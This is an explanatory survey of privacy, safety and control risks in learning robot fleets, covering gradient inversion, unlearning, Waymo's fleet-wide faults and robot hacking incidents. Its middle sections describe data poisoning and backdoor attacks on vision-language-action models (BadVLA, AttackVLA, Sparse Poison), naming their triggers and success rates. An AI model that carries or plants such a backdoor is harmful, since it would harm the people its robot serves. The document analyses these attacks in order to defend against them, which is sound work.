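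In a study with 12 people, a robot arm assembled each person's sandwich order when it received their key. The method leaked significantly less than one of two alternatives. It was also better on average at making the right sandwich, but not significantly better than every alternative. In simulation, one network held the preferences of about 16 users before its performance began to decline.

The lock protects people from one another more than from the company, which needs their preferences to train the policy. The sandwich study also used 32-bit keys, which have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone with a copy of the policy could try them all by computer. Full encryption would be stronger, but Christie and colleagues found that running a network on encrypted data could be ten million times slower.

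Workers' traits also need protection. Gong and colleagues describe a surgical model that learned a separate numerical profile for each surgeon. The profiles captured the surgeons' style and skill well enough to identify them. A hospital that deleted all its surgical videos but kept the model would still have a record of each surgeon's skill.

### Filtering before upload

The surest way to keep data out of a policy is never to send it to the cloud. A robot can blur faces, cut out screens and papers, or discard whole recordings before anything leaves the house. Gong and colleagues describe a system that disguises pictures before a cloud service detects objects in them, and a proposal for cameras that discard unneeded detail before forming a picture.

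A filter can only remove sensitive data it recognises, and it will miss some. It can also remove what the learner needs, since a robot can't learn to hand someone a cup from recordings without hands. A robot's path around a wheelchair reveals the wheelchair even if the filter erases it from every frame. Encryption doesn't hide the timing and size of uploads, and researchers have used these to work out when a robot vacuum was cleaning and what a household's routines were. Installing a filter also doesn't change recordings that were already collected.

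### Keeping the recordings at home

*FedVLA* (2025) applies federated learning, in which robots share model updates instead of recordings, to VLAs because the data needed for fine-tuning often come from people's homes. One round works like this. The server sends out the current parameters θ, each home k trains on its n_k recordings and returns a change Δ_k, and the server computes a weighted average:

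θ_new = θ + Σ_k (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Here n is the total number of recordings. For example, suppose a parameter has the value 2.00 and three homes each return a change to it. Home A has 100 recordings and returns +0.30, home B has 50 and returns −0.10, and home C has 50 and returns +0.20. The average change, weighted by recordings, is (100 × 0.30 − 50 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.175, so the new value is 2.175. The server receives no pictures, but the changes it receives show that home B differs from the others.

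An update to a model with millions of parameters can reveal the pictures it trained on. In the simplest case, the model's output is w · x + b, where x is a list of pixel values. If the model trains on one picture and its output is off by 0.5, the gradient (the direction and size of the correction) is 0.5x for the weights w and 0.5 for b. If two of the pixels are 0.2 and 0.9, the server receives 0.10 and 0.45 for their weights and 0.5 for b. It can recover the exact pixels by dividing the first two numbers by the third.

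Real networks have many layers, and an update usually mixes many pictures. Attackers therefore often start with a random guess at the data, compute the update it would have caused, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) used this method on simulated control and driving tasks to recover the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Different guesses can produce the same update, so the attack ruled out those in which the next situation couldn't follow from the action. The laws of motion therefore help an attacker who targets robot data. The attacker in the paper also had a sample of similar data, 0.3% of the size of the training set.

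Mixing many images in a batch protects them less than researchers used to think. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) adapts a technique from error-correcting codes in which each recovered item helps uncover the next. With this technique, an observer who didn't interfere with training recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128.

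VLA developers often use LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. A smaller update carries less information, but Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, show that this isn't enough to protect the data. In their attack, whoever runs the server designs the network so that the update also carries information about where each part of a picture belongs. For pictures only 32 pixels wide, this reduced the reconstruction error roughly tenfold. In a robot fleet, the company would run the server and design the network, so federated learning alone offers little assurance of privacy to a household that doesn't trust the company.

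These attacks may not work as well on a real fleet. Badiya and colleagues mostly reconstructed one picture per update, a set-up that *GUIDE* (2025) calls unrealistic when criticising an earlier attack. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked updates from a single training step, but a robot would probably take many steps before sending an update, which would combine gradients from different batches and versions of the model. *NL-SME* (2025) improves reconstruction from such updates, but its tests used small images. None of these attacks targeted a VLA trained on video from a home.

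*RoboFL* (2026), a federated robot learning system, keeps trajectories at each institution but offers no formal privacy guarantee, and warns that updates may still leak information. *ForgeVLA* (2026) notes that developers can add secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In the example above, the three homes' weighted changes are 30, −5 and 10. If the homes agree on secret numbers that add up to zero, such as 8, −3 and −5, they can send 38, −8 and 5. The sum is still 35, but the server can't work out any home's share. Hiding the individual updates also makes it harder to spot a home that sends a poisoned one.

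Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the finished policy was still trained on everyone's recordings, and an attack like the one by Peng and colleagues requires only the policy. Federated learning also makes deletion harder to check, because each household's contribution has been added to a sum that nobody can separate back into its parts.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what the finished policy can reveal. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard definition. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible results:

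Pr( M(D₁) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( M(D₂) ∈ S ) + δ

Training must be almost as likely to produce a given policy without your entry as with it. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, someone who thinks it equally likely that your entry was or wasn't in the data can become at most e/(1 + e), or 73%, certain that it was. Someone who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. Under the same settings, a membership attack with 1% false alarms could find at most 2.7% of the training entries, compared with the 70% that Peng and colleagues found on OpenVLA. At ε = 8, however, someone who starts at 50% could reach 99.97%, so a company's claim of differential privacy means very little if it doesn't give ε.

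A differential privacy guarantee also needs a definition of what counts as an entry. If each trajectory is an entry protected at ε = 1, a household that contributes 100 trajectories is protected only at ε = 100, which is no protection in practice. The guarantee needs to cover everything a household sent.

The usual way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024) describes as ordinary training with noisy gradients. The learner shortens any example's gradient that is longer than C, adds up the gradients, adds random noise and divides by the number of examples B. The noise has to be large enough to hide any single example, which reduces accuracy. If the noise added for each parameter has standard deviation C, its total length after averaging is about C√d/B, where d is the number of parameters. With a million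 parameters, the noise is about ten times as long as the longest possible average gradient when there are 100 examples, and about a tenth as long when there are 10,000.

Large fleets can therefore offer more privacy than small ones. But the noise hides whatever only a few households have in common, such as a ramp or an unusual way of storing medicine, so the policy is likely to serve those households worse. Differential privacy also conflicts with personalisation, because a policy that would be nearly the same without your household's data can't have learned much about how you like things done.

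Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't cover what other people's data reveal about you. If a policy learns from thousands of homes that people who keep a certain device by the bed have sleep apnoea, it can infer from your device that you have the condition, even if you never shared any data. Peng and colleagues didn't include differentially private training among the five defences they tried, so it remains unclear how much it would degrade a VLA's movements.

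### Making a policy forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data after training. The dependable way is to retrain from scratch without the data, which takes a lot of computation for a large policy. A company can reduce the computation by dividing its data into, for example, 20 parts and training a separate model on each, so that one deletion requires retraining only one model. But if the company assigns each household to one part at random and 20 households ask for deletion, it will have to retrain about 13 of the 20 models on average. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which loses much of the benefit of pooling.

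Most researchers therefore adjust the finished model instead. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, did this with OpenVLA and one of Physical Intelligence's models. Their method changes selected parts of the policy to minimise:

L_retain + λ_feat · L_feat − λ_f · L_forget − λ_m · L_mismatch

The first two terms preserve the policy's other skills and its vision. L_forget is the policy's error on the data to be forgotten, and L_mismatch measures how far its behaviour on those data has moved from the original. Both have a minus sign, so training makes them larger. The λs set the balance between the terms.

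Raising the error alone badly damaged the robot's other skills, and OpenVLA then succeeded at only 40% of its tasks. With the full method it succeeded at 78%, but it still showed the unwanted behaviour in 5% of tests. The researchers also compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter, as a developer might do to fit it on a robot's own computer. The unwanted behaviour then rose from 5% to 8% of tests with the full method, and from 5% to 16% when only the error had been raised, so the policy had apparently kept some of what it was meant to forget.

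Ranjan and Polyzou wanted to remove behaviours, such as reaching for the wrong cup or towards a person's hand. None of their six measures tests whether an attacker could still tell that the model had trained on the deleted recordings, and they say the method doesn't provide certified erasure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also uses unlearning to correct a recurring fault. No one seems to have published a test yet of whether a membership attack succeeds after one household's recordings are removed from a VLA.

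Such a test might well fail, because a high error on a recording doesn't mean the policy never saw it. Suppose a policy's typical error is 0.1 on recordings it trained on and 0.3 on new ones. Unlearning should raise the error on the deleted recordings to 0.3, so that they look like new ones. If it raises the error to 0.9, they stand out even more than before, and an attacker can find them by looking for unusually bad predictions.

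An earlier method for simpler learning agents, *TrajDeleter* (2024), also makes the agent perform worse in the situations it should forget. According to the paper's own audit, it removed 94.8% of the targeted trajectories. If a family asked for its recordings to be deleted this way but kept its household robot, the robot might become clumsy in their kitchen.

Many families would also make requests at different times, and Ranjan and Polyzou warn that repeated requests could gradually degrade the policy. Each correction applies to only one version of the policy. Older versions may still be running on robots that have been offline, or in copies that other laboratories have downloaded.

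### Orders to delete the model

Regulators can order a company to delete a model without first determining what personal data it retains. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Everalbum, whose photo app had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required the company behind the app to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected without parents' permission.

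The 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, is the most relevant to household robots. The FTC accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. All three companies settled, so no court ruled in these cases on how far such an order can go.

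In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It added that these authorities could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

An order to delete a trained model would be much harsher for a robot fleet than for a photo app. If unlawful recordings from a few hundred homes went into the shared policy, deleting the policy would disable every robot until the company had a replacement. A regulator might hesitate to do that to people who rely on care robots. It could instead let the company go back to the last version trained before the unlawful recordings were added and retrain from there, but the robots would lose whatever they had learned about safety since then.

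This also requires the company to know which recordings went into which version. Gong and colleagues find that robots often lack unified records of where their data came from and how their models changed. Without such records, a company might have to go back to a policy from before its robots entered anyone's home.

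## How safe and unsafe lessons spread through a fleet

A fleet that pools its experience can learn about dangers that most of its robots will never meet. Suppose that once in 10,000 days of robot work, a toddler crawls behind a robot as it backs away from the oven. A single robot would meet this about once in 27 years, while a fleet of 10,000 would meet it about once a day. If one near-miss leads to a better policy, the other 9,999 robots benefit without a near-miss of their own.

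On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, the company restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars the same day. It used map changes and weather rules to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. A taxi firm could have warned 3,791 human drivers about those roads, but it couldn't have made them all stay off them.

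A fleet can share a warning within hours but may take much longer to learn a skill. Waymo's staff had told the cars where not to drive, but the cars hadn't learned to handle floods, and the company was still developing a final repair when it filed the report in May. That month it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, several more got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

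Waymo's reports on its faults cover software releases, maps and operating rules, but not how much of any repair came from training. This makes them good evidence about fleets that share software, but weaker evidence about fleets that share learning. *Learning from Fleet Experience* provides the best evidence on pooled training, but the training it describes reduced failures such as badly packed phones, not accidents.

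### When every robot has the same fault

The update channel carries mistakes as easily as repairs. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many machines fail together because they share the same fault. The average number of failures doesn't reveal this risk. Take N = 10,000 robots, each with a chance p = 0.001 of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np = 10, whether the robots fail independently or all together. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from that average, is very different:

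- Independent faults: σ = √( N · p · (1 − p) ) ≈ 3
- One shared fault: σ = N · √( p · (1 − p) ) ≈ 316

If faults are independent, between 4 and 16 robots fail on about 96% of days, so the company can hire enough repair staff to handle them. If the robots share one fault, all 10,000 fail together on one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The chance of at least one mass failure in a year is about 31%. If these are care robots, a mass failure may leave 10,000 people needing help to get out of bed that morning, and no company keeps that many spare carers.

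Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two robots' failures, then:

σ = √( N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ] )

A correlation of only 0.01 between faults gives a standard deviation of about 32, ten times as high as if the faults were independent. Someone comparing two robots would hardly notice such a weak correlation, but it matters in a large fleet.

Robots that share a fault don't always fail at the same time, because each one fails only in a situation that triggers the fault. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses one by one over several months, but many of them stalled within a few hours during a power cut in San Francisco.

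### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, the company changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars with the new software sometimes stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The existing features caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

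All 3,067 of Waymo's driverless cars had the defect. Most of the fleet received the software release in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company sent out a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 related citations, but none had hit anyone or anything. Waymo had repaired every car before it filed the recall in December, whereas in an ordinary recall owners get a letter and some never take the car in.

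The problem continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

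Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January Austin's school district had counted 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Every car can receive the same repair and still have the problem if the repair is incomplete.

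The fault was also rare per school-bus encounter. Blad quotes Waymo's safety chief saying its cars safely handle thousands of these encounters a week. If they had 2,000 a week that autumn, the 12 citations over about seven weeks come to fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. Citations miss some violations, but a fault anywhere near that rare is hard to find before release.

### Dark traffic lights

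On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that the car may go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a cautious rule from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but in the evening the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

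A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 workers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. If cars send 35 requests a minute, they rarely wait long. If they send 50, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, some of which were unrelated to dark signals. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck heading to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended service about ten minutes later.

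Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. Each car was being careful when it asked for help, but they all depended on the same remote staff, so the backup failed for many cars at once.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxi fleets can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants backup remote staff for disasters. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes both. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests from its cars, and it can now mark a whole area as blacked out so that the cars send fewer requests.

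Waymo's trouble with roadworks has been harder to fix. In its notice of a June 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, resumed them in July and stopped them again in all its US markets in November. By then, three of its cars had driven into the same closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and California had banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways.

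### Where bad lessons come from

A shared learning loop can pick up bad lessons from accidental errors in the data, data poisoning, backdoors, and training that helps one task but harms another.

The remote worker's "No" about the school bus was probably an honest error. The NTSB doesn't suggest that Waymo trained on it. But a company that trained on such answers could teach a whole fleet to drive past flashing lights, especially if many workers made the same mistake, such as overlooking the lights in low sun. Bad habits that robots learn from users spread the same way.

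Wrong labels do more damage when the policy is weak. Suppose operators mark 2% of attempts wrongly, and the policy imitates every attempt marked as a success. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, about 0.5% of the attempts it imitates are failures. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, that share rises to about 7.5%, because there are many more failures to mislabel.

Training can also improve one skill at the expense of another, or make a policy worse overall, as it did when AgiBot used only eight robots for phone packaging. Waymo's August release had a similar trade-off. It was meant to improve the cars' predictions of other road users, but they got worse at staying stopped for school buses. That change may have been hand-written code rather than learned behavior.

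In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts training data so that the trained policy misbehaves. Crude poisoning is easy to spot. *BadVLA* (2025) tested simple poisoning methods for comparison. They left a simulated robot unable to complete any task, so an owner would never have released the policy.

A backdoor is harder to find because the policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain object or phrase. With the main method in *BadVLA*, the trigger made a simulated robot fail in up to 100% of attempts. Without the trigger, one backdoored policy succeeded 93.3% of the time on a set of long tasks, compared with 96.7% for a clean policy.

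It is harder to make a robot do a different job of the attacker's choice. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this on three VLAs in simulation. The attack worked about 75% of the time on OpenVLA, 52% on a second model and a little under half the time on a third. On the longest tasks, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's job only 19% of the time. They also trained a real robot arm on data in which 4% of the demonstrations were poisoned. In half of the trials with the trigger present, the arm did what the attacker wanted, such as putting fried chicken in the rubbish.

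A year later, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reported a stronger result with only 1% of the data poisoned. In one simulated benchmark, the robot carried out the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered attempts. It still succeeded at 95.2% of its normal tasks, so someone who tested only those would have little reason to suspect an attack.

If 10,000 robots contributed equally, a malicious customer would have to own 100 of them to supply 1% of the data and 400 to supply 4%, which is a lot. The 1% result also required control over how the policy was trained, which a customer wouldn't have. It is more relevant to a dishonest supplier of trained policies, and many developers start from a policy that someone else trained.

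Federated learning can make poisoning easier because the server never sees the recordings behind an update. Suppose nine homes each return a change of +0.1 to some parameter, and a tenth returns −2.0. With equal weights, the average is −0.11, so one home has reversed the direction of the change. If the server takes the median, the middle value, it gets +0.1. But the median also ignores an honest home with unusual needs, and it won't stop a large group of homes that all send slightly bad updates. Secure aggregation also rules out an ordinary median because it hides the individual updates from the server.

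### Catching a bad update

Data screening works best against accidental errors. A second person can check a sample of the labels, and software can discard attempts recorded with a broken camera. But poisoned demonstrations can look like good work. A recording of an arm gently dropping chicken into a bin is fine if somebody asked for it, so a reviewer has to compare the movement with the instruction. Screening the training data also doesn't protect the robot once it is running. Gong and colleagues point out that a compromised cloud service could give false information to a sound model.

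Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested this on models that take in images and text but don't control robots. After clean training, five of six backdoors in one model still worked more than 83% of the time. In another model, the training nearly eliminated one backdoor but lowered the score on ordinary questions from about 84 to 9. The paper's own method, which removes particular directions in the model's parameters, worked much better. A company therefore can't count on months of clean fleet data to remove a backdoor.

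Software can also look for signs of a backdoor while the robot works, as *TMT* (2026) proposes. *TMT* also tried to clean three backdoored policies, which afterwards still succeeded at 92% to 95% of their normal tasks in simulation. These preliminary results show that the robots remained useful, but they don't show whether the backdoors were gone.

A company can test each new policy on held-out robots, which contributed no data to it, to see whether the policy depends on the quirks of the robots it learned from. Such tests are much less useful for finding rare faults. Yu and colleagues gave each of their policies 120 attempts, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has an 11% chance of appearing in a test of that size. A backdoor won't appear unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

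Staged release extends the test to ordinary work. The company sends the update to a small part of the fleet and holds back the rest. If a fault occurs with probability q on each robot-day, and the faults are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once with n robots in d days is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n · d)

With 100 robots, seven days and q = 0.001, this is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%.

| Test group | Robot-days | Chance that the fault appears |
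|---|---|---|
| 100 robots for 1 day | 100 | 10% |
| 100 robots for 7 days | 700 | 50% |
| 100 robots for 30 days | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 robots for 7 days | 7,000 | 99.9% |

In half of all cases, then, the company would see a week without faults, send the update to all 10,000 robots and get about ten faults a day. A week without faults can't rule out a fault more than four times as common. If a fault occurs once in 234 robot-days, there is still a 5% chance that 100 robots show none in seven days, and the full fleet would then have about 43 faults a day.

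Somebody also has to recognise the fault. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first school-bus case in September, but its engineers didn't identify the behaviour until October. A trial during a dry week won't show how cars behave in a flood, and a trial in employees' flats won't show much about how robots behave in farmhouses.

Delaying an update also carries risk when the update fixes something dangerous. Suppose the old policy injures someone once in 10,000 robot-days. If the company withholds the update from 9,900 robots for a week, it should expect about seven injuries that an immediate release might have prevented. A simple restriction, such as Waymo's rule to avoid roads that might flood, can reasonably go out faster than a new way of moving, because its effects are easier to predict.

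If a fault gets through, the company can roll back to an earlier version. In the school-bus case, this would have removed the new behaviour, along with anything else the August release had improved. It wouldn't have helped with floods, because the flood recall covers software going back to March 2022. If a backdoor goes unnoticed for months, the older versions may contain it too. Rollback also leaves the bad recordings in the pool, so the next round of training can bring the fault back. Anyone who takes control of the update channel can skip the staged release and block the rollback.

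### A controller that does not learn

The last defence is a separate program between the policy and the motors, with fixed rules that training can't change. It checks each movement u that the policy proposes. If the rules forbid u, the controller replaces it with the nearest movement they allow:

u_safe = arg min_(v ∈ S(o)) ‖v − u‖

Here S(o) is the set of allowed movements in the situation o. Take a wheeled robot that is rolling towards a person who is standing still at distance x. If the robot moves at speed s, needs t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, it can stop in time only if:

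s · t + s² / (2a) ≤ x

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the speed limit is about 0.9 metres per second at a distance of half a metre, and 0.36 at 10 centimetres. If the policy's command is 2 metres per second, the controller cuts the speed to the limit, whether the command came from a wrong label, a poisoned demonstration or a backdoor. Engineers can check a short rule like this far more thoroughly than they can check a neural network.

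The rule works only if the robot correctly locates the person. Cameras get dirty, and the software that recognises people is often a trained network with faults. The controller also can't detect what a movement is for, so the arm that threw away the chicken could have done so slowly and without touching anyone. A rule against passing school buses with flashing lights would be sensible, but the car still has to recognise the lights.

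Stopping isn't always safe either, as the blocked fire truck showed. A care robot that freezes while lifting a patient may do more harm than one that finishes a slightly risky movement. A bad fixed rule can also cause the same failure in every robot that runs it. Waymo's rule about asking for confirmation was meant to make each car safer, but it helped jam the streets.

A company can limit this by using several policies and controllers. Suppose it divides the 10,000 robots into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own version, and each version has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. Ten robots still fail a day on average, but the standard deviation falls from 316 to 100, and a day when every robot fails becomes almost impossible. However, the company has to test ten versions, and a repair for one may not work on the others.

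## Who controls the robots and the model they share

A company that divides its fleet into ten groups still chooses which policy each group runs, writes the fixed rules and decides when to roll back. A robot's owner has much less control, even though the robot is in their home.

Control over a connected robot consists of at least six powers, and different people can hold them. The table shows a typical division for a home robot that depends on its maker's servers. The cloud host is the company that rents out the data centre.

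| Power | Owner | Bystander | Maker | Cloud host | Government | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the data | What the app shows | No | Yes | Unless the maker encrypts it | With a legal order | Through a flaw |
| Change the policy | No | No | Yes | Only by abusing its access | By ordering the maker to | Through the update channel |
| Give commands | Yes | Perhaps by voice | Yes | Only by abusing its access | By ordering the maker to | Through a flaw |
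| Stop the robot | By switch or app | By a switch within reach | Remotely | By cutting off the servers | By ordering the maker to | Through a flaw |
| Refuse an update | Sometimes | No | By not sending it | By cutting off the servers | By forbidding it | By blocking it |
| Leave the service | Yes, but the robot may stop working | Only by leaving the room | By closing | By ending the contract | Does not apply | Does not apply |

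Governments and intruders get most of their power through the maker. If the maker can look into every home, a court can order it to look, and someone who steals its passwords can look too.

### When the maker closes

In December 2024, the Pasadena company Embodied told customers it was closing. It made Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children between 5 and 10. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* explains that Moxie held conversations using a language model in the cloud, so it couldn't do its main job without the company's servers. According to Latin Times (2024), a funding round had fallen through, the robots would stop working "within days", and only people who had bought one in the previous 30 days would get a refund.

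Embodied then released OpenMoxie, a program that owners could run at home in place of the company's servers. In its letter to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told them to install one last update before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest, and warned them to expect no support or security patches.

Owners could leave the service only because the maker made that possible in its last weeks. A family that missed the deadline could be left with a robot that no longer worked. A maker could instead deposit its server software with a third party, which would release it if the company closed. Someone would still have to pay for the computers to run it, though, and a policy that needs a data centre won't run on a family's laptop. A robot that runs its policy on board would keep moving, but it would stop getting repairs and new skills.

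### An update the owner does not want

If a new version makes a robot start entering bedrooms unasked, its owner may want to keep the old one. The closest documented dispute concerns a DJI app for flying drones. River Loop Security's *Security Questions Regarding the Recent DJI Go 4 App* (2021) found that the app still installed new versions from outside Google's app store, a year after another security firm had criticised the practice. Some users had complained in reviews about the automatic updates. DJI had defended the function, saying it served "the very important safety goal" of preventing certain misuse.

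Refusing an update can endanger people who had no part in the decision. If the new version also stops the robot from backing into toddlers, an owner who refuses it leaves visitors' children at risk of being hit.

With ordinary software, a company can often send security repairs separately from new features. It can't easily do this with a trained policy, because different behaviours are spread through the same parameters. If an update makes the robot behave better around toddlers but also makes it start entering bedrooms, the owner has to accept both changes or neither. If the company kept household rules in a separate controller, the owner could accept the update and still keep the robot out of the bedroom.

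### When a state wants access

A government can demand recordings, order a change to the robots or forbid the maker from updating them. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), Google retrieved video from a Nest doorbell camera in early 2026 for an abduction investigation, despite earlier indications that the footage was gone. An owner may therefore be wrong to think that a recording no longer exists.

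The worry is greater when the servers belong to a foreign company. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. It connected to outside servers within five seconds of starting and sent them a status report every five minutes without telling the user. The reports covered the battery, the robot's posture, the force and temperature of each joint, and which programs were running. The researchers reported that the servers were in China and claimed that Chinese law could give the state access.

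The researchers couldn't confirm that the robot sent sound or pictures, though it had the equipment and software to do so. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes, but they measured around 1 megabit a second on the main connection, or almost 39 megabytes every five minutes. The paper doesn't explain what made up the rest of the traffic.

Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and need the user's permission to connect. It said connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). The captured reports mostly fit the description "health status", but the two sides still disagree about where the data went and whether users had agreed. The researchers report no case of the Chinese state obtaining any of it. Mayoral-Vilches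 also founded Alias Robotics, a robot security company that develops the kind of defences the paper recommends.

The longer report on the same robot, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), adds that the program that manages the G1's updates also receives commands. A government that could give orders to whoever runs that connection might be able to send commands to the robot as well as collect data from it.

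Moving the servers changes which government can demand the data. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which supplies chips for a Unitree robot, has said that data from the robots will stay in the United States. American authorities could still ask for it. If only the owner can decrypt the recordings, the maker can't hand them over, but it also can't train on them in the usual way.

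### One intruder, thousands of robots

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with his own robot's credentials. The servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could drive the robots, watch live video, listen through the microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. He told The Verge that he had tested the access with a friend (*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*).

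DroneXL (2026) calls the failure basic. The servers checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but didn't limit him to his own robot. Of the six powers, he had the power to see the data and the power to give commands. The reports don't mention whether he could change the robots' software.

DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January, and it sent out automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL reported that at least one other flaw was still open on 17 February. In DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), the company says it has fixed the issue and found no evidence of misuse, and it attributes the unusual activity "largely" to security researchers. DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his findings. It also points to the Romo's security certificates, but if the vacuum already had them in February, they didn't prevent the server flaw.

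Unitree's robots had a different weakness, in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that anyone nearby could use it to take complete control of four models of robot dogs and humanoids, and said that an infected robot could then infect others in range. They had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. A year later, independent researchers had not documented a public software fix for this flaw, according to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which relies on another outlet's report.

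Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes a second way into the G1, which the researcher Olivier Laflamme found. He showed that one robot could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree fixed the part of the problem on its servers by early August and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he called the process close to ideal. The rest of the problem was in the robot's own software, and SC Media (2026) reported on 27 August that nobody had publicly confirmed a fixed version.

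How far such an infection spreads depends on how many robots are within range of each other. If each infected robot infects R others on average, and R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) robots, including the first. In a suburb where few robots are within Bluetooth range of each other, R might be 0.2, and the average outbreak would reach 1.25 robots. In a warehouse with 50 robots in range of one another, a single infected robot might infect them all. Azdoufal was connected to thousands of homes through one server, so he didn't need the infection to spread from robot to robot.

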